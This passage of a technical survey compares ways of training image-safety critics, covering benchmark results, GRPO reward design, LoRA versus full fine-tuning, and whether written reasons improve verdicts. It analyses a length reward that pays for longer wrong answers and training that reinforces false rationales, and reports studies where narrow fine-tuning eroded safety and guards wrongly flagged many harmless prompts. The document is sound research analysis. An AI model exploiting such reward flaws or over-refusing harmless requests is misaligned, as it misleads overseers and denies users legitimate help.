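The table shows results on the 824 test samples. The comparison dates from 2024 and early 2025 and uses the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. ImageGuard is another open image guard, and omni-moderation is OpenAI's moderation service.

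| Model | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LlavaGuard 7B | 90.8% | 91.4% | 88.0% |
| LlavaGuard 0.5B | 88.7% | 86.7% | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 56.0% | 81.1% |
| ImageGuard | 71.0% | 83.3% | 61.0% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 66.9% | 45.2% | 47.5% |
| Llava-OneVision 7B, untuned | 60.8% | 29.2% | 75.0% |

The clearest result is that tuning raised balanced accuracy by 30 points. Model size mattered much less, since the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored within about two points of the 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model's balanced accuracy was 93.9% on clear cases and 87.8% on borderline images. Helff and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels keep even a perfect critic from scoring 100%.

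The lead over GPT-4o is harder to interpret. LlavaGuard was trained on images from the same collection as the test set, labelled by the same team under the same policy, while GPT-4o was given only the policy text. Some of the gap may therefore come from LlavaGuard having learned how this team applies its own rules, such as how suggestive a gesture has to be before it counts as explicit. People who reviewed LlavaGuard's answers on images from other collections agreed with 88% of its verdicts and 81% of its rationales.

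Xu and colleagues tested a 34-billion-parameter version of LlavaGuard on other data, and its accuracy was 21% on a set of violent images and zero on a small set of weapon images. This may be partly because the rules differ. SafeVision's weapons category covers any image that contains a gun, so the image of our soldier would be unsafe, whereas LlavaGuard had learned to treat lawful weapons as safe.

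SafeVision's results also depend on the test. On held-out images from its own dataset, it scored 92.0%, against 83.4% for GPT-4o. On UnsafeBench, which other researchers built, the two were almost level at 71.4% and 70.3%. On LlavaGuard's data, SafeVision was better than LlavaGuard at naming the exact category (79.5% against 68.8%) but no better at telling safe from unsafe (83.9% against 84.6%).

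The training procedure seems to have mattered more than the amount of data. Xu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on their dataset of more than 500,000 images without the procedure, and it scored 63.1% on their test. The same model scored 73.4% with the procedure and only LlavaGuard's small dataset, and 91.8% with the procedure and the larger dataset.

That procedure includes several rounds of self-refinement. After each round, GPT-4o examines the model's mistakes and extends the policy if the images fall outside its definitions. Three other vision-language models and SafeVision itself then vote on which training images to keep, and SafeVision's vote counts for more in each round. In a smaller trial, updating both the model and the policy gave 80.1% accuracy after three rounds, compared with 75.2% for updating only the model. However, the votes could remove correctly labelled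 images that SafeVision consistently misjudges, and it would then never learn from them.

### Learning from its own answers

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score what the model writes. A safety label is enough for that, so the model doesn't need example answers to copy. Liu and colleagues train GuardReasoner-VL with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against other answers to the same input.

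For each input, the model writes a group of G answers, and a reward formula gives each one a score rᵢ. GRPO turns the scores into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model judges the image of the soldier four times, earning 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If three answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.75. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +0.6 and the wrong one about −1.7, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong one less likely. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that image.

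To keep each update small, GRPO tracks the ratio Kᵢ, which is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The quantity to maximise is the group's average of

min(Kᵢ × Aᵢ, clip(Kᵢ, 1 − B, 1 + B) × Aᵢ),

where "clip" keeps the ratio within the stated limits. With B = 0.2, making a good answer more than 20% likelier brings no further gain in that update. Liu and colleagues start at 0.2 and shrink B during training, so that the model explores early and settles down later. Their formula shrinks it quickly. In a run of 100 steps, B would fall to about 0.02 by step 20.

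Kᵢ is the ratio for the whole answer, including the rationale. When an answer ends in the right verdict, GRPO reinforces every sentence before the verdict, even those that are false or irrelevant to it.

### GuardReasoner-VL's two stages

The first stage, which Liu and colleagues call a cold start, is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They trained all the weights of the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, for three passes over the corpus with GPT-4o's reasoning steps. Without this stage, the model would seldom produce reasoning in the required format, and reinforcement learning would have few correctly formatted answers to reward.

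The second stage uses harder examples, selected by running the fine-tuned model four times on every training sample and keeping those it got wrong every time. Such a sample may be difficult, but it may also be mislabelled, especially since the model had already trained on it three times. The images include some from UnsafeBench, whose annotators often disagreed, so this stage may concentrate on disputed cases.

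They then joined random pairs of these samples by combining the texts and merging the images. The new sample counts as harmful if either original was harmful. For example, if the soldier at his checkpoint is joined with a photograph of a beating, the right answer for the combined image is "harmful". This trains the model to find a harmful part in a mostly harmless whole. The labelling rule can fail when two harmless parts become harmful together, as a picture and a caption do in many hateful memes. The joined samples make up 20% of the 12,000 used in this stage, and the model writes 16 answers to each sample.

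### What the reward pays for

GuardReasoner-VL gives two labels, one for the user's request and one for the AI assistant's response. Its basic score, s, is half a point for each correct label, or zero if the answer breaks the required format. The reward is

r = (s − 1) / min(ℓ, β)²,

where ℓ is the length of the reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is a cap. The standard model uses β = 1. A version called Eco, meant to write less, uses β = 1/6.

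Suppose a user uploads the photograph of the soldier and asks for a caption, and the assistant writes a harmless one. The critic correctly labels the response harmless but wrongly labels the request harmful, so s = 0.5 and the numerator is −0.5. The reward is −0.5 / (1/16) = −8 at a length of 1/4 and −0.5 / (1/4) = −2 at a length of 1/2, so the longer answer gets a much smaller penalty for the same mistake.

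| Labels | Standard, length 1/4 | Standard, length 1/2 | Eco, either length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One right | −8 | −2 | −18 |
| Both wrong | −16 | −4 | −36 |

Liu and colleagues intend this to encourage more thought on problems the model gets wrong. But the length term can outweigh correctness. In the standard version, a long answer with both labels wrong (−4) scores higher than a shorter answer with one label right (−8). If all 16 answers to a sample are completely wrong, their scores differ only by length, so GRPO pushes the model towards the longest. Such groups are probably common at first, because the selected samples are ones the model had got wrong four times in a row. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote longer answers as this stage went on. The Eco version's answers grew slightly and then levelled off, as expected, since it gains nothing from length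 beyond 1/6.

The reward doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning. Two answers with the same labels, length and format earn the same reward, even if one describes the soldier accurately and the other puts him beside an ambulance that isn't there. Liu and colleagues also leave out a standard part of GRPO, a penalty for drifting away from the model that the cold start produced, so no explicit term keeps the rationales close to GPT-4o's either.

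Training does give the model some indirect encouragement to write accurate rationales. When the verdict depends on the reasoning, training is more likely to reinforce a rationale that leads to the right verdict, and accurate descriptions should often do that better than inaccurate ones. But training equally reinforces a false statement that happens to lead to the right label. Other developers have tried to reward grounding directly.

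### How GuardReasoner-VL performed

The table gives F1 scores for the 7-billion-parameter models and for the larger Llama Guard 3 Vision.

| Test | GuardReasoner-VL | Eco version | Qwen2.5-VL, untuned | Llama Guard 3 Vision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests, text | 79.9% | 79.8% | 58.0% | 67.2% |
| Requests, image only | 70.8% | 64.8% | 43.9% | 0.5% |
| Requests, text and image | 85.6% | 85.3% | 66.0% | 54.9% |
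| Responses, text | 79.4% | 79.5% | 62.3% | 59.3% |
| Responses, text and image | 73.2% | 70.8% | 60.0% | 41.4% |

Liu and colleagues report an average lead of 19 points over the runner-up, which is the untuned version of the same Qwen model, so the figure shows what their training added more than how the model compares with a rival guard. The tests with images also come from the same collections as the training data. On text alone, GuardReasoner 8B, an earlier text-only model from the same line of work, did slightly better on both tasks, at 81.1% and 81.2%.

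Eco generates 14% fewer tokens than the standard version. Liu and colleagues describe the two as performing comparably because the average F1 falls by only about one point, but it falls by six points on images with no accompanying text.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time. Supervised training with reasoning gave better scores than the same training with labels only, and training on images alone made the model worse at text. In the second stage, scores fell when they removed the joined samples, the shrinking clip range or the length term. The length term improved the verdicts, but that does not show that the longer rationales were better explanations.

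### Video, audio and a gentler length penalty

Zhu and colleagues extended the method to video and audio in GuardReasoner-Omni. A guard for still images can check a video frame by frame and flag it if any frame is unsafe, but it misses harm that lies in the sequence. Their example is a step-by-step tutorial on assembling a dangerous device, in which no single frame breaks a rule. GuardReasoner-Omni processes the video as a whole, sampling one frame per second up to 128 frames. It also processes sound directly, so it can pick up a hostile tone of voice that a transcript would lose.

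The training set has 181,000 samples. Larger models were given the correct labels and wrote the reasoning for them, as GPT-4o had done. This time, a judge model checked whether each rationale supported the label and was true to the input, and the writing model corrected any problems the judge found. Since the judge also had the label, it could catch an invented detail, such as an ambulance, more easily than a wrong label.

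For the reinforcement learning stage, Zhu and colleagues sampled eight answers per input and kept only inputs with both right and wrong answers. This removes inputs the model always gets wrong, including many that are probably mislabelled, and makes it likely that rewards will differ within a group of answers to the same input.

They also reversed the length incentive. A fully correct answer scores 1, minus a deduction if it is longer than 250 tokens, and a half-right answer scores 0.5 at any length. The deduction is 0.4 × tanh((L − 250) / 250), where L is the number of tokens and tanh levels off at 1. A correct answer of 500 tokens therefore scores about 0.70, and no correct answer scores below 0.6, so a correct answer always scores higher than a half-right one. The reward still contains no term for the content of the rationale.

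In detecting harmful requests with images, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 of 92.4%, against 76.1% for GuardReasoner-VL. Almost half the weight in that average comes from one benchmark, SPA-VL, where the new model scored 99.6% after training on data from the same source. On LlavaGuard's images the two models were nearly equal, at 71.1% and 70.1%, and on VLGuard the new model was slightly worse. Neither model's prompt contains a written policy, which may limit both on LlavaGuard's data, where the labels follow detailed rules.

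On UCF-Crime, a set of surveillance videos, GuardReasoner-Omni scored 89.9%, compared with 76.1% for GuardReasoner-VL working frame by frame. Its audio results varied more. The model scored almost 100% on spoken attempts to trick an AI model into breaking its rules, but only 45.4% on MuTox, a collection of toxic speech in many languages.

Zhu and colleagues also measured what reinforcement learning added to the copying stage.

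| 7B model | F1, requests | F1, responses | Average tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised training only | 85.4% | 71.8% | 280 |
| With GRPO, no length penalty | 86.1% | 73.1% | 280 |
| With GRPO and length penalty | 86.4% | 72.9% | 177 |

GRPO raised F1 by only about one point on each task, so the model already had nearly all its accuracy after supervised training. GRPO changed the rationales more, cutting their length by more than a third with almost no effect on the verdicts. Much of what the model had learned to write by copying was evidently not needed to reach a verdict.

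## What does low-rank fine-tuning save, and what does it leave unchanged?

The supervised loss and the GRPO reward determine how a critic's weights should change, but developers choose separately how many weights to train. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which means seven billion numbers for a 7-billion-parameter model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the existing weights and trains a small number of new ones beside them.

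Low-rank fine-tuning reduces the resources needed for training and storage. It doesn't make the finished critic run faster, and many recipes leave the part of the model that processes images unchanged.

### A small correction to a large matrix

Most of a language model's weights belong to matrices. A layer takes a vector x and multiplies it by a matrix W. Full fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW, where ΔW has as many entries as W. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that the useful part of ΔW is simple enough to write as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The layer's output becomes

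h = W·x + (α/r)·B·A·x.

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer picks the rank r, which is usually small. Training changes only A and B, which together form an adapter.

A reduces x to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into an adjustment to the output. At rank 16, the adapter's adjustment depends on only 16 weighted sums of x's entries and can move the output in only 16 independent directions.

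Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B and A have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 entries each, so training adjusts 131,072 values, 0.78% of the number in W. This count is proportional to the rank, so at rank 128 it would be 6.25% of the number in W.

A starts with random values and B with zeros, so their product is zero and training begins from exactly the original model. If both started at zero, neither would change, because the gradient for each matrix is proportional to the other. The factor α/r sets the strength of the adjustment. Hu and colleagues found that tuning α is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate, so they kept α fixed. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) divides α by √r instead, because under the original formula the gradients shrink as the rank grows. With its settings, α = 64 and r = 16,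 the factor is 16 rather than 4.

### Where the memory goes

During full fine-tuning, a GPU has to hold each weight, its gradient and two running averages that Adam, the usual optimiser, uses to choose the size of the next step. The weight and gradient commonly take two bytes each and the averages four bytes each, for a total of 12 bytes per weight. A 7-billion-parameter critic then needs 84 GB before counting intermediate results, slightly more than an 80 GB data-centre GPU can hold. The same calculation gives 780 GB for a 65-billion-parameter model, in line with the figure in *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023).

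A frozen weight takes up only its own two bytes, so memory for the 7-billion-parameter critic drops to 14 GB plus a little for the adapters. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, the size of the frozen weights. Training was only about 25% faster, since every example still has to pass through the whole model.

QLoRA shrinks the frozen weights too. It splits them into blocks of 64, divides each block by its largest absolute value, and rounds every result to one of 16 levels, so each weight takes four bits instead of sixteen. The levels are closer together near zero, where most weights are. Each block also needs a scale factor, which at 32 bits would add half a bit per weight. QLoRA compresses the scale factors too, reducing this overhead to 0.127 bits per weight. When a layer runs, the software converts its weights back to 16 bits for the multiplication.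 The adapters stay at 16 bits.

QLoRA, which trains small adapters on top of frozen 4-bit weights, can fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model in under 48 GB of memory, which fits on a single GPU. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Dettmers and colleagues measured 5 GB for the frozen weights and 26 MB for the adapters, so shrinking the adapters with a lower rank would save almost no more memory. They found no loss of quality compared with 16-bit fine-tuning, but they tested this on general language tasks, not on safety judgements about images.

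Once in use, a critic tuned with LoRA is no smaller or faster than a fully tuned one. A developer can add (α/r)·B·A to W once and store the result, which is the same size as W. The merged critic writes just as many tokens, so LoRA does not shorten the wait for a verdict when the critic gives its reasons first.

### One model, several policies

Adapters are small enough to make several versions of a critic practical. A company could keep one base model and train one adapter on a strict weapons rule like SafeVision's for a children's site, and another on a more lenient rule like LlavaGuard's for a news archive. The image of the soldier at his checkpoint would then fail on the children's site but pass in the archive. Ten fully tuned 7-billion-parameter critics would take up 140 GB, while one base model with ten 26 MB adapters would take up about 14.3 GB.

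Switching adapters means subtracting one adapter's product from W and adding another's. Hu and colleagues point out that a merged model can use only one adapter at a time. A platform that wants to judge a mixed batch of images under different policies has to keep the adapters separate and accept some extra computation.

Training each adapter on a single policy also conflicts with the idea of a written policy. It encourages the memorising that LlavaGuard's edited policies are supposed to prevent, and a platform would then have to retrain the adapter whenever the rules changed.

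### Where the adapters go

Adapters can go in three parts of a vision-language model: the language model, the projector and the image encoder. Adapters in the language model can change how the critic gets from image vectors to a verdict and how it words its reasons, but not the vectors the encoder produces.

Developers also choose which matrices to adapt within each part. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which control how much each token draws on the others. When Dettmers and colleagues adapted just two of those matrices per layer, the usual practice at the time, they could not match full fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model. To match it, they had to put adapters on every linear layer of the language model, and the rank of those adapters then made no difference.

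The published recipes for image guards vary a good deal:

- ResponseGuard, the fast label-only guard from *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, has a low-rank adapter on a 2-billion-parameter model and a small new head that outputs the probability of harm. Its image encoder stays frozen. The paper does not give the rank.
- SafeLLaVA and SafeQwen2.5-VL come from ETRI, a South Korean research institute. They are assistants, not critics, but each contains what Zhu and colleagues describe as a lightweight classifier that sorts images into 20 safety categories. ETRI trained the classifier and the assistant's answers together on HoliSafe, a set of 10,215 safety examples, mixed with about 10,000 ordinary ones. The language model has adapters of rank 128 in SafeLLaVA (with α = 256) and rank 64 in SafeQwen2.5-VL (with α = 64).
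- SafeVision uses low-rank training in its first stage, as described earlier.

It is unclear whether ETRI trained the image encoder. The recipe lists the encoder among the components trained with the language loss, but SafeLLaVA otherwise follows the original LLaVA procedure, which keeps the encoder frozen.

"Full fine-tuning" can be just as ambiguous. *Qwen Look Again* (2025) describes full-parameter training of Qwen2.5-VL with the image encoder and projector frozen. GuardReasoner-VL was fully fine-tuned from the same base model, yet the ResponseGuard paper describes its image encoder as frozen, which makes sense if "full" refers only to the language model. LlavaGuard's learning rate of 0.00002 is typical of full fine-tuning, and LoRA rates are often ten times higher. This is only weak evidence that LlavaGuard was fully fine-tuned, because ETRI trained its adapters at rates between 0.00001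 and 0.00005.

Model size often determines whether researchers use full fine-tuning or LoRA. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained every weight of a text guard with 395 million parameters but used LoRA for the larger models.

Outside safety, *VisReason* (2025) follows the common pattern for visual reasoning, using rank-32 adapters and freezing the image encoder. *VisionFoundry* (2026), which aims to improve visual perception, does train the encoder, at a fifth to a tenth of the projector's learning rate. For one model, Llama 3.2 Vision, it trains the encoder and projector but freezes the language model, so that the model forgets less of what it already knew.

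### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same vision-language critic, trained to write both verdicts and rationales. The closest evidence comes from text models. Alderete and colleagues trained two 400-million-parameter models, a text generator and a classifier that outputs only a label, to label users' prompts safe or unsafe, using 29,095 examples. The LoRA versions had rank-16 adapters on every linear layer and trained about 2% as many weights as the fully fine-tuned versions.

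They repeated most conditions with 15 random seeds, far more than usual for this kind of study. The table gives average balanced accuracy on held-out prompts from the same dataset.

| Model and learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier, preset rates | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| Classifier, tuned rates | 84.4% | 84.1% |
| Generator, verdict only, preset rates | 78.7% | 81.3% |
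| Generator, verdict then reason, preset rates | 82.7% | 82.6% |

At learning rates taken from earlier work, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by two to three points wherever the model was trained on labels alone. For the classifier, this lead vanished when the team tuned the rate for each method. LoRA was much more sensitive to the learning rate. At five times its preset rate, it fell to 68.0% on the validation data, while full fine-tuning at five times its own preset rate still scored 83.2%. Differences between the two methods when each is tested at a single learning rate may therefore mostly reflect how well those rates were chosen.

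The last row is relevant to critics like LlavaGuard, which also write a reason after the verdict. Adding the reason raised LoRA's accuracy by 4.0 points and full fine-tuning's by only 1.3, which closed the gap between them. A fixed sentence of the same length did not help LoRA, while reasons borrowed from other prompts with the same label gave 60% of the 4.0-point gain. Alderete and colleagues suggest that a low-rank update may depend more than full fine-tuning does on the continuing training signal from varied text, but they did not test this. They also did not tune the generator's learning rates for the main comparison. Halving the rate for the verdict-only LoRA model raised its accuracy by 1.7 points, so the 4.0-point gain may come partly from a badly tuned baseline.

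The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning seems minor compared with how often the trained models flagged harmless prompts. With either method, the small models wrongly flagged between 27% and 66% of harmless prompts that look harmful. An 8-billion-parameter model that was given instructions, but that the team did not fine-tune for safety, flagged 2% to 3%. That model was about twenty times larger, which may explain some of the difference.

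The best comparison of full fine-tuning and LoRA with images comes from a related task, responding safely to risky pictures. In *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models*, Liu, Nie and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant called SafeVLM to do this. They froze the image encoder, added a second projector for safety features, and then tuned the language model either fully or with LoRA. GPT-4 gave the answers an average score of 8.18 out of 10 with full fine-tuning and 8.26 with LoRA. Full fine-tuning scored higher on pornographic images (7.49 against 6.82) and LoRA on cyberbullying (7.20 against 6.43). The paper's results don't show how much scores vary between training runs, so these differences may be noise.

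### Does a frozen image encoder limit the critic?

The language model gets information about the picture only through the image encoder's output. Suppose one photograph shows the soldier with his finger on the trigger and another shows it resting on the guard. If the encoder produces almost the same vectors for both, no adapter in the language model can reliably distinguish them. A frozen encoder therefore limits a critic in principle, and this matters in practice if current encoders lose details that safety judgements need.

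*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* proposes that they do, and that this explains why guards do worse on images than on text, and it offers three measurements.

ResponseGuard's precision averages 81.7% on text tests and 67.7% on tests with images, while its recall falls much less, from 87.1% to 81.9%. So a larger share of the items it flags in the image tests are harmless. This would fit a guard that perceives images poorly, but precision also depends on how many harmful items a test contains. A guard that catches 80% of harmful items and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones has a precision of 80% if half the items are harmful, and 63% if 30% are. Some of the test images come from UnsafeBench, whose disputed labels could also lower precision.

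For the second measurement, the paper took the internal vector of a reasoning guard, the 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-VL, at the point where it gives its verdict, and looked for a single direction that separates harmful from harmless inputs. The score is the AUC, the probability that a random harmful input lies further along that direction than a random harmless one. It was 90.9% for text and 75.0% for images, where 50% is chance. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a poorly chosen one can't affect these results. However, the vector comes from near the end of the language model, so the information could have been lost at any earlier stage, including after the encoder had captured it.

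The third measurement is of attention, the weights that set how much a token draws on each earlier one. At the verdict, the reasoning guard placed about 6% of its attention on image tokens, compared with 47% if attention were spread evenly. The paper warns that this doesn't prove the guard didn't use the image. A guard that writes its reasons first can, by the time it reaches the verdict, draw on its own description of the image without going back to the image tokens. If the guard did make too little use of the image, the problem would be in how the language model uses the image vectors, and adapters can change that use.

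The paper presents the explanation as a hypothesis, and none of its experiments unfroze the encoder. In a related experiment, adding a trainable visual path to ResponseGuard did not improve its overall score. The paper presents this result as a sign that image judgements need a stronger encoder, but it could equally mean that the encoder was not the problem.

A direct test would be to train the same critic on the same data with the encoder frozen, with adapters on it, and with all its weights trainable. A simple classifier trained only on the encoder's output would also help. If it could separate harmful images from harmless ones well, the encoder would have kept the necessary information, and researchers could look for the problem in the language model instead.

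### What narrow training does to the rest of the model

The adapter affects every input that passes through the layer, so the model's behaviour can change even though W is frozen. A critic trained only on safety verdicts may therefore change in ways that its developers never test. With LoRA, they can remove the adapter to get the original model back, but they lose the new skill too.

LoRA seems to protect unrelated skills in some cases. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), text models tuned for safety with LoRA became about as safe as fully fine-tuned ones but lost less of their skill in mathematics, science and coding.

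Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, found a case where LoRA weakened safety more than full fine-tuning did. They compared versions of LLaVA-1.5 trained on the same general image-and-text data, in which a safety filter flagged 247 examples as unsafe. Before any visual training, the 7-billion-parameter language model complied with 3.3% of harmful text requests. Afterwards, the fully tuned version complied with 6.5% and the LoRA version with 10.6%. When the team removed the flagged examples and trained again, the rates were 5.8% for the fully tuned version and 6.0% for LoRA. Zong and colleagues suspect that LoRA learns more readily from small amounts of data, including harmful examples.

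Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, tested a much harsher case. They built a dataset of about 1,800 pairs of face photographs and questions, with answers full of racial stereotypes, and trained Google's open 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on 1,500 of them for a single pass. The adapters covered the linear layers of both the vision and language components, at ranks from 8 to 256.

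The test used 250 questions about ordinary photographs and 150 text-only questions, all unrelated to the training topic. For each question, another AI model rated three answers from 0 to 100 for how harmful or biased they were, and the study used the worst of the three ratings. The original model averaged 1.4 on the photograph questions.

| Adapter rank | Questions about photographs | Text-only questions |
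| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 39.1 | 1.2 |
| 128 | 70.7 | 41.2 |
| 256 | 71.4 | not stated |

A low rank reduced the damage but did not prevent it. At rank 8, a developer who tested the model only with text would have seen almost nothing wrong. Gulati and Raval also report a score of 39.12 for a training mix with just 10% harmful data. That score and its margin of error are identical to those reported for rank 8, so one of the two results may be a copying mistake.

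Two repairs each worked only partly. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated topic brought the rank-128 model down from 70.7 to 40.8. Steering, which subtracts the average difference between the tuned and original models' internal activations while the model runs, brought it down to 50.4 at best.

The study covers one model and relies on one AI judge, and its training answers were deliberately harmful. A critic is also trained on harmful pictures, but its training answers label and explain the harm, so there is no reason to expect the same collapse. Errors in the rationales are a more plausible source of problems. For example, if many rationales wrongly treat a group of people as suspicious, the critic could do the same on images unlike those in its training set.

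ETRI's models give a better idea of the side effects of ordinary safety training. Average scores on four general vision tests changed by between +0.3 and −1.2 points across six models, although the 27-billion-parameter model lost 4.9 points on a test of college-level questions. Adding 10,000 ordinary examples to the training mix reduced the smallest SafeLLaVA's refusals of harmless requests from 1.0% to 0.3%, but raised the success rate of attacks from 10.4% to 15.4%.

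## Does writing a reason make the verdict more accurate?

A developer can train the critic to write its reason before the verdict, after it or not at all, regardless of which weights are trained. Reasons take time to generate, so a developer who only wants accurate verdicts needs to know whether they help. On the standard tests, reasons mostly don't improve accuracy when everything else is kept the same. They seem to help with difficult policies, but they cause problems for platforms that can tolerate very few false alarms.

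### Why a reason might help

To apply LlavaGuard's weapons rule to the soldier, the critic has to find the rifle, work out whether he carries it legally, look for signs of violence and combine the answers. A label-only guard must do all this in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, while a critic that reasons first can write down each finding and use it in later steps.

The written findings add no information, since the critic produced them from an image and a policy it already had. Na makes this point about text guards, but accepts that writing a reason could still make the decision easier to compute. In long multiplication, for example, every intermediate line follows from the two original numbers, but few people get the right answer without writing those lines down. Na doubts that moderation is this kind of problem, citing earlier research in which step-by-step reasoning helped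 mainly with mathematics and symbolic puzzles.

A reason written after the verdict can't help in this way, but learning to write one can still improve a model, as it did for Alderete and colleagues' small text models. Rationales may therefore be useful for training even if writing one doesn't improve the verdict it accompanies.

### Removing only the reason

GuardReasoner-VL beats Llama Guard 3 Vision by a wide margin, but the two guards differ in base model, size, training data and training method, as well as in whether they reason. A fair test would train the same base model twice on the same examples, once with the rationales and once without. GuardReasoner-VL reports its own test of this kind, in which reasoning helped. Na ran one on text, with three random seeds, and found no benefit.

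Na used the 127,465 training examples from GuardReasoner, the earlier text-only guard. Na trained one version of each model to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and the other to write only the verdict. Each score below is the mean F1 across three tasks: detecting harmful requests, detecting harmful responses, and telling refusals from compliance.

| Base model | Reasoning, then verdict | Verdict only |
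| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 (1.24 billion parameters) | 81.35% | 81.42% |
| T5 (220 million parameters) | 72.97% | 80.02% |

The difference for Llama is well within the variation between seeds. The difference for T5 is large, but Na treats it only as supporting evidence, because it may come from training the model on correct text and then having it rely on its own output. Small errors in a long rationale can then add up before the model reaches the verdict.

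Each model was trained for only one pass over the data. This may have hurt the reasoning version's accuracy more, since the verdict is a small part of its loss. But the released GuardReasoner-1B, trained on the same corpus with its developers' full recipe, scores 82.05%, only 0.63 points above the label-only model trained for one pass.

Na draws the same conclusion for 3-billion-parameter models, but on weaker evidence. Na compares GuardReasoner-3B, which scores 82.50%, with LeanGuard, a label-only guard with 395 million parameters that scores 82.90%. The comparison shows that a small guard can match a larger one with about a hundredth of the compute. But LeanGuard also has a different, newer base model, so the comparison can't show what GuardReasoner-3B would score without reasoning.

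### Adding images

The closest comparison for images is between ResponseGuard, the fast label-only guard, and the 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-VL. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* describes training ResponseGuard on GuardReasoner-VL's corpus with the reasoning removed. The table gives F1 scores and includes Eco, the version of GuardReasoner-VL trained to write less.

| Test | ResponseGuard, 2B | GuardReasoner-VL, 3B | Eco version, 3B |
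| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responses, text | 79.71% | 78.83% | 79.31% |
| Responses, text and image | 71.60% | 71.19% | 72.01% |
| **Responses, all** | 77.31% | 76.56% | 77.14% |
| Requests, text | 77.76% | 78.74% | 78.43% |
| Requests, image only | 65.52% | 70.93% | 66.79% |
| Requests, text and image | 82.41% | 86.47% | 85.82% |
| **Requests, all** | 75.91% | 78.71% | 77.39% |

ResponseGuard is slightly ahead on responses but almost three points behind on requests, and most of that gap comes from the two tests with images. According to the paper, the cause is probably the frozen image encoders, which both guards have, rather than the missing reasoning.

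ResponseGuard and the reasoning guard differ in base model and training objective as well as in reasoning. In the same paper, SmolGuard-2B, a second label-only guard trained on the same data but with another base model, scored 60.23% on images alone, 5.3 points below ResponseGuard. The gap between ResponseGuard and the reasoning guard is about the same, at 5.4 points, so a better base model could account for all of it.

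Some evidence from the two reasoning guards suggests the opposite. They share a base model and a corpus, but the standard version's reward encourages longer outputs. On images alone, it beats Eco by 4.1 points at this size and by 6.0 points at 7 billion parameters, while on the other tests here the two are within a point of each other. Longer reasoning may help when the guard has only a picture to judge. The evidence is indirect, because the rewards also differ in other ways and both versions write some reasoning.

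The difference in speed is much clearer. The reasoning guard typically takes 10.12 seconds to write about 238 tokens and reach a verdict, about 150 times as long as the 67.6 milliseconds ResponseGuard takes on the same GPU. An image adds 88 milliseconds. If that delay applies to both guards, the ratio for images is closer to 65.

At that speed, ResponseGuard can recheck an AI assistant's reply after every sentence. When tested this way, it stopped 95.0% of harmful replies before they finished. It also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones, so a platform would need a stricter threshold for interrupting than the one in the test.

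### Hateful memes

In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that models that explained first usually did worse at judging hateful memes than the same models fine-tuned to give only a label. *Learn Before You Judge* reports the same pattern. Both results go against the expectation that reasoning first would help with memes, whose hateful meaning often depends on connecting a picture, a caption and some background knowledge. The two papers propose remedies, called ExPO-HM and ProKDA respectively.

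The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes, for versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. MAMI is a meme dataset for misogyny detection, and PrideMM contains memes about LGBTQ+ people.

| Model | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExPO-HM study: label only | 75.0% | 78.1% | 75.6% |
| ExPO-HM study: explains first, plain GRPO | 74.5% | 76.8% | 73.2% |
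| ExPO-HM study: explains first, full method | 81.1% | 82.3% | 78.7% |
| ProKDA study: label only | 75.2% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| ProKDA study: explains first | 70.9% | 74.3% | 76.5% |
| ProKDA study: full method, label first learned separately | 83.4% | 83.1% | 80.3% |

Explaining first lowered scores more in smaller models. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 63.4% on Hateful Memes with plain GRPO and 71.9% with the label-only version.

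Mei and colleagues blame explanations that often missed the group under attack or the type of attack, and a reward for a correct yes or no that gave the model little guidance about what it had missed. Their remedy imitates how companies train human moderators, who study a manual before they judge anything.

The model first learns to name the type of attack and the target, with a policy manual in its prompt that describes each one. It then trains with GRPO, using only these detailed labels for the first half of this stage. In the second half, it only has to decide whether the meme is hateful in half of the examples.

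The last ingredient is a reward based on how certain the model is once it has written its explanation e. For an input x and a decision d, this is the entropy

H = −Σ p(d | e, x) × log p(d | e, x), summed over the possible decisions.

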